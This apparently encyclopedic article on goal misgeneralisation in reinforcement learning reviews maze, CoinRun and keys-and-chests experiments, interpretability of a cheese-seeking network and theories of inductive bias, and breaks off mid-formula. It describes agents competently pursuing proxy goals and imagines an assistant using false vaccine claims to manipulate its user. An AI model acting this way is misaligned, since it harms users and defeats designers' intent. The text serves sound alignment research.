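# Goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning, and whether minimax regret training reduces it

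## What goal misgeneralisation is

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in new situations but behaves as if it pursued a goal other than the one its designer intended. Researchers study it mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The reward is correct and the agent scores well in training, but another goal would have led to nearly the same behaviour there, so designers can't tell from the scores which goal the agent will follow when the two conflict. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. It took the name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which extended the idea to other kinds of learning systems.

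### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study the problem with a simulated mouse in a maze. The maze is a 13-by-13 grid in which some squares are walls, and at each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right. Each run through the maze, called an episode, ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no other reward. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner.

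The reward function R assigns a number to each step, based on the situation before it, the action, and the situation after it. Here R encodes the intended goal of getting the cheese. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy, in practice by changing the weights of a neural network, to increase the rewards.

A level, written θ, is one fully specified maze, including its walls, the position of the cheese and the mouse's starting square. The level space is the set of all mazes that training could use, and a level distribution, written Λ, gives the probability of each. The distribution can differ in deployment, when the agent is used after training. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 out of 1,000 training mazes but can be anywhere in deployment.

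"Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, a different reward function that calls for much the same behaviour in most training mazes but not in some new ones. It can be defined as precisely as R, as a reward of 1 the first time the mouse enters the corner, but the mouse is never trained on it. A distinguishing level is a maze where a perfect corner-seeker can do badly by the intended goal, and α is the share of such levels in training, here about one in a thousand. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually creates a distinguishing level, unless walls seal the cheese off, because then no mouse can get it and the corner-seeker does as well as any other.

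### Return and regret

Rewards count for less the later they come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues set at 0.999. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode, and the expected return of policy π in level θ is

V(π; θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. E stands for the average over chance, both in the policy's choice of actions and in the environment's response. Averaging V(π; θ) over the levels in a distribution gives the policy's expected return on that distribution.

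Regret is the shortfall from the best that any policy could do in the same level:

G(π; θ) = V⋆(θ) − V(π; θ)

where V⋆(θ) is the highest expected return possible in θ. For the mouse, if the shortest path to the cheese takes d steps, V⋆(θ) is γᵈ⁻¹. Take a maze where the cheese lies ten steps away and nowhere near the corner. The best possible return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.991, and four different mice would fare as follows.

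| What the mouse does | Expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the cheese | 0.991 | 0 |
| Visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on step 30 | 0.971 | 0.020 |
| Takes the shortest path eight times in ten, otherwise sits in the corner | 0.793 | 0.198 |
| Always goes to the corner and stays there | 0 | 0.991 |

Because the discount is so mild, reaching the cheese slowly lowers the return only slightly, while missing it lowers the return by almost the full reward. A low return also doesn't always mean high regret. If the cheese is walled off, every policy earns 0, but no policy has any regret because 0 is the best possible return. High regret means that the mouse could have done better. This makes it attractive to train for minimax regret, which means making regret as small as possible on the levels where it is largest.

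### Lost skills, wrong rewards and wrong goals

Suppose that a trained mouse keeps missing the cheese in new mazes. One explanation is capability misgeneralisation, which means that the mouse's skills don't carry over to the new mazes. If its view of the maze is turned upside down, for instance, it may push against the same wall for all 128 steps. Shah and colleagues saw a similar failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map.

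Or the designer may have written the reward wrongly. Someone who noticed that the cheese is always in the corner might program a reward for reaching the corner. A mouse that runs past the cheese to get there then earns the full reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match the designer's actual preferences. It cites an agent that human supervisors trained to grab a ball with a claw. The agent learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and the supervisors rewarded it because this looked like grasping.

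In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, but the mouse goes to the corner instead, navigating the maze as skilfully as before. To someone watching a single maze, this looks the same as reward misspecification, where the designer mistakenly wrote the reward for the corner. On reaching the corner, the mouse receives a reward of 1 if the reward was written for the corner and 0 if it was written for the cheese. Correcting the reward function fixes misspecification but not goal misgeneralisation, because in that case the reward function was already correct.

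Shah and colleagues describe the two failures in terms of three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, the design objective is what the designer writes down, and the revealed objective is what best describes the agent's behaviour. Misspecification, often called outer misalignment, is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment, is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

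Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from a loss of skill. Langosco and colleagues define it as an agent acting in a goal-directed way in the new setting but earning little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task there, which they provisionally define as being able to learn it quickly with a little extra tuning. For example, a mouse might be so used to going to the corner that it never learned to steer by the cheese. If it runs purposefully to the wrong place, it meets the first definition, but whether it meets the second also depends on how fast it could learn to find the cheese. The distinction is even less clear outside toy worlds, since a wrong goal may itself lead to a breakdown of skill, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out.

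### What "goal" means here

Saying that the mouse pursues the corner describes its behaviour. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and they state that this requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. They draw on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that one can predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) quantify a similar idea. They treat an agent as directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming it optimises for that goal.

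Such descriptions can predict behaviour without examining the agent's internals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes that each held a single goal object. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and counted which one they reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. Training had not specified how the agents should choose between objects. Yet when the researchers gave each object one score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

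An agent's behaviour cannot single out one goal. In the training mazes, "cheese" and "corner" predict the same path. In the other mazes, "corner" predicts better, but "as far up and to the left as possible" may do equally well. MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in an environment with several rewarding squares. The best policy always walked to the nearest ones, so by their measure it appeared strongly directed at those squares alone, a narrower goal than the true reward function. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse that may want a particular piece of cheese, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

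That is a strong objection to talking about *the* goal of an agent, but a much weaker one to comparing two reward functions written down beforehand. A test of the mouse needs only that comparison. Abdel Sadek and colleagues score their trained policies on distinguishing levels twice, once by the cheese and once by the corner, and also check that the policies still do well when the cheese is in the corner. A mouse that scores high for the corner and low for the cheese has misgeneralised, even if its goal could be described more precisely.

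Behavioural tests have other weaknesses. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that no established method reliably attributes goals to agents. Poor performance may come from a lack of skill rather than the wrong goal. The language model they asked to cross a grid chose worse moves when the grids were larger or had more walls, though its task stayed the same. A system with the wrong goal might also behave well whenever doing so serves that goal.

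A network's internal representations can differ from what its behaviour suggests. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from Langosco and colleagues that had been trained with the cheese near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to that corner and sometimes to the cheese. They found that eleven of the 128 channels (grids of internal signals) in a layer halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. They then replaced the signals in these channels with signals from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement signals came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. So a network that often does not go to the cheese can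 still represent its position and use that information. Whether the network also represents the corner as a goal is a separate question. Ngo and colleagues reserve the term "internally-represented goals" for policies that consistently choose their behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes, and running to a corner does not by itself show that a policy does this.

### Why kept skills make a wrong goal worse

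An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that keeps them while pursuing the wrong goal can, as Langosco and colleagues put it, use them to reach arbitrarily bad states. The mouse's scores in the maze don't show this difference because no reward there is negative, so a mouse stuck against a wall and a mouse sitting in the corner both score 0. The difference does show in Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting task, where rewards can be negative. When they gave the agent a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and accumulated penalties, while doing nothing would usually have scored about 0.

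They also imagine an assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to arrange the social life of a user who always met her friends in restaurants. If its goal had become booking restaurants, it might keep booking them during the pandemic and talk her out of a video call, using its knowledge of her tastes and even false claims about vaccines. A less able assistant would only have got the booking wrong.

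Ngo and colleagues argue that better capabilities can make the failure worse. They consider an agent that plans with two learned parts: a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model, which estimates how much reward each situation brings. Suppose the mouse works this way, and its reward model has learned to assign high reward to the corner. While the transition model is poor, the mouse misjudges walls, wanders, and reaches the cheese by accident in perhaps three mazes out of ten. With a better transition model, it goes straight to the corner and reaches the cheese only when it lies on the way, say in one maze out of ten. The improvement lowers the mouse's average return from roughly 0.3 to 0.1.

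The argument assumes a reward model with a systematic bias, and it applies most clearly to agents whose planning splits into two parts like this. Many agents don't plan this way, and Ngo and colleagues offer the case as a source of intuition about them. Still, it is hard to avoid their conclusion that a change that would normally improve generalisation may be useless, or even harmful, when the agent has the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the same warning. Showing that a training method makes agents more capable in unfamiliar mazes therefore doesn't show whether they will go to the cheese.

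## Experiments in which agents pursued the wrong goal

### Two proposals from 2019

Researchers argued about goal misgeneralisation before anyone had produced a clear case of it. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed several studies in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. One was to look for models that learn a proxy, pursue it competently in unfamiliar conditions and score badly on the true reward.

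Hubinger then worked out one such experiment on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The test mazes are larger, and the arrow is somewhere else. An agent that finds its way through a larger maze to the arrow instead of the end has pursued a proxy. Here the intended goal is a place and the proxy is an object, the reverse of the mouse and its cheese. Hubinger warned that such an experiment could prove something trivial, because if a designer builds two reward functions that agree on every training level, it is unsurprising that the agent follows the wrong one.

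A few days later Matthew Barnett suggested a game in which the proxy is a step towards the reward. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, but collecting keys earns nothing. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that only seeks keys will come across enough chests along the way. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce. Barnett compared the keys to calories, which were scarce for early humans and which people still crave now that food is abundant.

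### The coin at the end of the level

Two years later, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built versions of both ideas. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported the results under an older name for the problem, and a revised version became the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. The team used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, so that agents could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. Each agent saw the screen and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The team trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

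In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. During testing, the researchers put it in a random reachable place. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often missed it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as well as before. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from an ordinary loss of skill, which they illustrated by altering the contrast of the image the agent received. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) also tested an agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it too ran past the coin on their modified levels.

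The team then trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, and tested all of them with the coin placed at random. The agents trained at 2% skipped the coin and ran to the end about a third as often as agents trained with the coin always at the end, and higher percentages reduced this failure further. However, the agents trained with randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often, which offset part of the gain.

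As defined for the mouse, α was at most 0.02. Although 2% is a small share, it amounts to 2,000 levels out of 100,000. The researchers could make those levels easily because they knew which proxy they wanted to break. A designer who hasn't noticed the proxy wouldn't know how to make them.

"Get to the end of the level" only approximately describes what the agent had learned. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which guides the actor's learning by estimating how much return will follow from each situation. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

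Next they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through it and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor behaved as if its goal were to move right, while the critic's estimates were consistent with the goal of reaching the wall. So even a critic with perfect estimates might not prevent goal misgeneralisation, since the actor can learn its own proxy.

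### Mazes, keys and chests

The mouse-and-cheese maze comes from another task by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

A slightly different training set gave a less extreme result. Mini and colleagues examined a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where the network had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner, it reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time.

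In both CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agent could learn to pursue either a position or an object. To see what would happen without a fixed position, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem that appeared in random places, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent almost always went to the star, following colour over shape. In the 2022 version of the experiment, which used different shapes, the agent chose the object in the training colour in 89% of 102 trials. These results are weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the CoinRun result. The training reward was for reaching a yellow gem, which does not determine whether a yellow star or a red gem is closer to the intended goal, so going to the star is a mistake only if the designer wanted gems.

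For Barnett's game, the team trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, even though half the keys would have been enough. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right of the screen.

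The agent still opened chests, so it lost less reward than the agent that skipped the coin. Most of the loss came from delay, which lowers the discounted return, and from episodes that ended with chests unopened. But the experiment addresses Hubinger's worry about triviality better than CoinRun does, because nobody had arranged for collecting keys to earn the same reward as opening chests. Keys were useful for getting the reward, and the agent kept collecting them when they were no longer useful.

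### Agents and devices

To call these agents goal-directed, one needs some way of telling a goal-directed agent from one that just reacts to what is in front of it. Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test from earlier work by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau and others. It starts from a trajectory τ, the record of the situations an agent met and the actions it took, and asks which of two broad hypotheses makes that record more probable:

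p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p(τ | d)

The agent mixture, p_agt, covers many possible reward functions R. For each R, p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R fairly well would produce the trajectory τ, and η_agt(R) is the prior weight on R. The device mixture, p_dev, does the same for devices d, which are fixed rules that turn an observation into an action without regard to any outcome. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns a low reward in the new setting and, on average over its trajectories there, p_agt is greater than p_dev.

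The check used a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were all the accessible squares, weighted equally, together with the intended goal. The hypothetical agents moved at random some fraction of the time and otherwise took a best step towards their goal. The calculation averaged over all such fractions from 0 to 1. The hypothetical devices could react only to whether the square ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The researchers then wrote four kinds of behaviour by hand and computed how well each mixture explained them. A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

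| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to a goal that is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from a new start, unless it hits the memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

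The formula correctly identified the lost skill. It classified the policy with the wrong goal and the policy with the right one the same way, as it should, since both head efficiently for a particular square and only the reward distinguishes them. The formula has not been used to classify the CoinRun agent, though, and these scripted paths were easy cases. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights over goals, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. The result also depends on which devices are included in the comparison, since a device that can distinguish only four types of square is unlikely to explain a long, direct walk.

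### Trees, partners and redundant questions

Shah and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other kinds of learning. In one experiment, a reinforcement learning agent in a gridworld gets a reward for each tree it chops. Trees grow back faster when more are left, so the best long-run policy is to chop sparingly. The agent never stops learning, and there is no separate test phase.

At first the agent is so slow that chopping trees as fast as possible does no harm. As it becomes more skilful, it cuts down the whole forest. In the experiment the trees eventually returned and the agent recovered, but the companion post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that with a small change to the environment, extinct trees would never come back and the agent could never recover. Unlike in the coin experiment, nobody changed the environment to cause the failure. The agent's own progress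 made "chop fast" and "chop as many as possible over time" call for different actions, so continuing to train an agent after release doesn't remove the problem.

The sphere-visiting agent described earlier, which followed a misleading guide, also learned by reinforcement. It made this mistake because its partner in training visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the partner earned the same rewards as knowing the order. DeepMind (2022), where the researchers worked, says they did not design this behaviour. The example came from earlier work on cultural transmission, in which agents learn by watching others.

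The team's example with Gopher, a large language model, did not involve reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted it with examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an arithmetic expression. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it could ask what 6 was before answering. One can describe this as pursuing the goal "ask a question, then answer" instead of "work out the answer". But a model that copies the format of its examples would be expected to do the same, so this is the least persuasive of the three as evidence about goals.

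These examples don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers went looking for it and sometimes had to work hard to produce it. In another reinforcement learning task, a gridworld with monsters, an agent needed shields in its short training episodes but should have switched to collecting apples in longer ones. It kept collecting shields. That result took several adjustments, according to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*. At one stage the agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, until the researchers made the monsters faster. The Gopher example worked immediately, and the example with the misleading partner took no special effort. Other attempts failed. The team suspected that a language model used to summarising news would invent facts when it summarised essays. It sometimes did, but its overall behaviour looked more strange than competent.

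Outside purpose-built tasks, it can be hard to tell whether a model misgeneralised its goal or was trained on the wrong reward. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, partly by reinforcement learning from human ratings, and intended it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Yet it would give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, and InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have given such advice a high score and others a low one. If the raters would have preferred a refusal, the model misgeneralised its goal; otherwise, the ratings rewarded the wrong behaviour.

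### Are these only shortcuts?

A sceptic can describe the CoinRun agent without mentioning goals. It learned the rule "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way", which worked in every training level and stopped working when the coin moved. Such shortcuts are common in machine learning. If an image classifier's training images show cows only in Alpine pastures, it will often fail to recognise a cow on a beach, but people don't usually conclude that it has the wrong goal. The agent's behaviour at the permeable wall gives this view some support, since an agent whose goal was the end of the level should have stopped there.

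*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how an agent can learn shortcuts from its own routine, which the paper calls policy confounding. In one maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal once, at the start, and must then walk to the goal of the same colour. It gets +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. A trained agent always takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, so it can soon rely on its position instead of remembering the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal.

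The formal definition compares what the agent observes on its usual route with what would happen if someone placed it there:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

Here Φ(s) is the part of situation s that the agent uses, a is its action, and "do" marks an intervention from outside. On the usual route, arriving at the green goal always brings +1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal by hand, the reward could be +1 or −1, since the signal could have been either colour. Confounding also occurs when the two sides agree on rewards but differ on what happens next. To check that agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues swapped it in the agent's record of past observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap changed them a great deal near the end of the upper path.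 After 100,000, it changed them at the start and hardly anywhere else.

An agent's habit can look like a wrong goal. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot that fetches coffee by way of a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot takes a longer route to the coffee machine, through the printer room, and comes back with a photocopy. An onlooker might well conclude that its goal was to make copies.

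"Goal" here only describes behaviour, so an agent that has learned a shortcut can also be pursuing a wrong goal. Describing an agent as having a goal is useful if it predicts skilful behaviour in new levels. When an image classifier mislabels a cow, attributing a goal to it predicts nothing beyond the wrong label. In the maze, saying that the agent's goal is to reach the top-right corner predicts its whole route, even though it must often turn away from the corner to get there. An agent that followed a rule such as "go up and right" would get stuck in the first dead end. The maze is therefore better evidence of goal misgeneralisation than CoinRun, where the agent mostly has to move right.

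The internal evidence also counts against a blind habit, at least in the maze. Mini and colleagues used three measures of distance to predict whether their network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close, even allowing for the length of the path. When the researchers changed one of the 32,768 signals in the layer that tracks the cheese, the network often went to the place the altered signal indicated, though less reliably for places far from its usual path to the top right corner. A network following a memorised sequence of turns would not respond this way. But these signals track the cheese, so the network may still steer towards the corner by something closer to the sceptic's rule.

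The two kinds of failure differ in where the misleading correlation comes from, which affects how to fix them. In CoinRun, the researchers built it into the levels. Suau and colleagues point out that the agent's own policy creates it in the maze with the coloured signal, where the test leads the agent along paths that were already possible in the original environment. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, distinguishes failures like the one in the maze from those caused by new rewards, observations or rules of movement.

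More varied experience in the same environment can help when the agent's own routine causes the failure. PPO agents stopped deteriorating in the icy maze when random actions replaced 20% of their own during training. Agents that used a different algorithm, DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, did not deteriorate when the store held the last 100,000 experiences, but did when it held only the last 10,000. Random actions failed in a corridor task where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. They would help even less in CoinRun, because the coin is at the far right of every training level, however much the agent explores. The agent can learn the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the far right only from levels where the coin is elsewhere.

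## Why training settles on one goal and not another

If one mouse seeks the cheese and another seeks the corner, but they behave identically in every training maze, they earn the same rewards. Training changes a network only in response to the rewards it earns, so nothing in training pushes the second mouse to become like the first. Which goal the network learns then depends on its architecture, its random starting weights, the learning algorithm and the order of its experiences. Researchers call the resulting tendencies inductive biases.

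Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires a training environment that is varied enough to teach robust skills and that contains a proxy goal. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so they conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases. They expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they either use simpler features or are denser, meaning that the agent achieves them more often. Keys, for example, were a denser goal than chests. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

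A small difference in reward may not be enough to overcome these biases. In one set of runs, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right of the maze, and made the region larger from run to run. Going to the exact corner then no longer always led to the cheese, even in training. The agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

### Colour, shape and chance

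In the colour-and-shape experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. A natural explanation is that colour is simpler than shape, since the agent receives colours directly but has to learn to recognise shapes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tested this explanation by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the task with 5-by-5 mazes.

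Most of the first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training mazes.

The likely reason is that the agents receive images as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. A green line looks much like the yellow line from training in the green grid but not in the red one, so an agent that relies on the red grid goes to the gem instead. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the background black and offered a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong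 preference.

Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice between two grids. However, an agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Someone who trained only a handful of agents would probably not have seen this behaviour.

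### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young asked whether an agent's training alone is enough to predict its preferences. They trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, with a single goal object, such as a red cross, in each training stage. The goals came in three colours and four shapes, giving twelve objects. The researchers trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, making 108 agents in all. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in at least one stage. Tests on all 298 agents covered 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen as a goal.

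The agents' preferences were coherent enough that a single score per object predicted their choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Old preferences could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. If the same happens with the cheese and the corner, an agent that learns about the corner first may learn less about the cheese from later mazes where the cheese is in the corner.

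To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a small model of training, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes. Write 1 for each feature the object has and 0 for the rest.
2. Collect the ten adjustable numbers in a list w, and calculate an object's value as v = φ · Sw. The matrix S, which is the same for every agent, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
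3. Calculate the probability that the agent reaches the goal object, instead of running out of time, as p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).
4. Simulate a training stage by taking 100 small steps in w, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). The entropy h(p) is highest when p is one half, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The number τ sets its weight.
5. For a second stage, change the goal and continue from the current w.
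6. For a test maze with objects a and b, assign probabilities to "reaches a", "reaches b" and "reaches neither" in the proportions e^v(a), e^v(b) and 1.

If there is no distractor, each step in w is proportional to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The step shrinks to zero as v approaches 1/τ. This accounts for the agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross. Red already had value when the second stage began, so the red cross started closer to 1/τ, and little learning remained for its shape.

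Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value of w to the agents' behaviour, 57 numbers in all. We can use the fitted S to calculate how a preference spreads from the goal to other objects. Suppose that w starts at zero and training runs until v reaches 1/τ. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the red cross's value, and a red ring has 25%. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond has 42% of the goal's value, and a red ring has 47%. The real agent trained on the red cross also favoured shape over colour, and the one trained on the red diamond favoured colour over shape.

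In 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Leaving out episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered the figure to 79.03%. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.28% on the first measure, so the earlier stage mattered. But a version that ignored the order of the stages scored 87.10%, almost as high as the full model. Order had a marked effect when the two goals shared a feature, but it explained little of the overall variation.

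In a harder test, the model was fitted only to agents with one training stage and then used to predict the behaviour of agents with two. Its error was about half that of treating every outcome as equally likely, which is good evidence that preferences follow from training history in a regular way. However, each agent was trained with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change a preference. All the agents also used the same kind of network and learning algorithm.

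The model also doesn't explain why crosses matter more than diamonds, because Brown and Young obtained S from the agents' choices. They attribute the general preference for shape to convolutional networks, a type of network for processing images, which earlier studies had found to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and theirs usually followed colour.

### Several tendencies in one network

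Training may not settle on a single goal. Mini and colleagues studied the maze network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, looking for separate influences on its behaviour. They recorded its internal signals in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's signals, the network was much less likely to turn towards the cheese and often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect.

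The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right point was higher up. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The two tendencies were therefore at least partly separate, and the researchers could change one without rewriting the other.

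Editing all eleven channels that tracked the cheese steered the network less well than moving the cheese itself, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too. A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer represent a direction, such as "go up" or "go right". These channels pointed towards the cheese when it was in the top-right region, but often still pointed to the top right when it was elsewhere. These findings help to locate the error, but they don't explain why training produced it.

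### The case for simplicity

Many researchers suspect that training favours simple goals. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, offers a possible geometric reason. A simple goal constrains fewer of the network's weights, so more combinations of weights produce it. In a network with three weights, fixing one leaves a surface of possible solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, which a search is less likely to hit. One commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

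*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) develops a mathematical theory along these lines. It models an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, instead of adjusting one network. The learner starts with a prior probability for each setting w. After n episodes, it multiplies that prior by exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is the regret of w estimated from those episodes, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

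Now take a setting w₀ that has lower regret than its neighbours, or at least no higher. The total probability of a small region around it is proportional to exp(−Fₙ), where Fₙ, the free energy, is approximately

Fₙ ≈ nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n

The learner favours regions with low free energy, so higher regret (the first term) can be offset by lower complexity (the second). The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights must be set for the network to perform as well as it does at w₀. As t shrinks towards zero, the volume of nearby settings whose regret is less than t above that of w₀ shrinks roughly as t to the power λ. In the simplest case, each weight that needs an exact value adds ½ to λ, so λ is ½ for the surface in the three-weight example and 1 for the line.

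Because n grows much faster than log n, regret matters more as the learner gains experience. Suppose that seeking the corner has more regret than seeking the cheese, by δG, but a smaller λ, by δλ. The idealised learner prefers the corner until n reaches a critical value n*, given by

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

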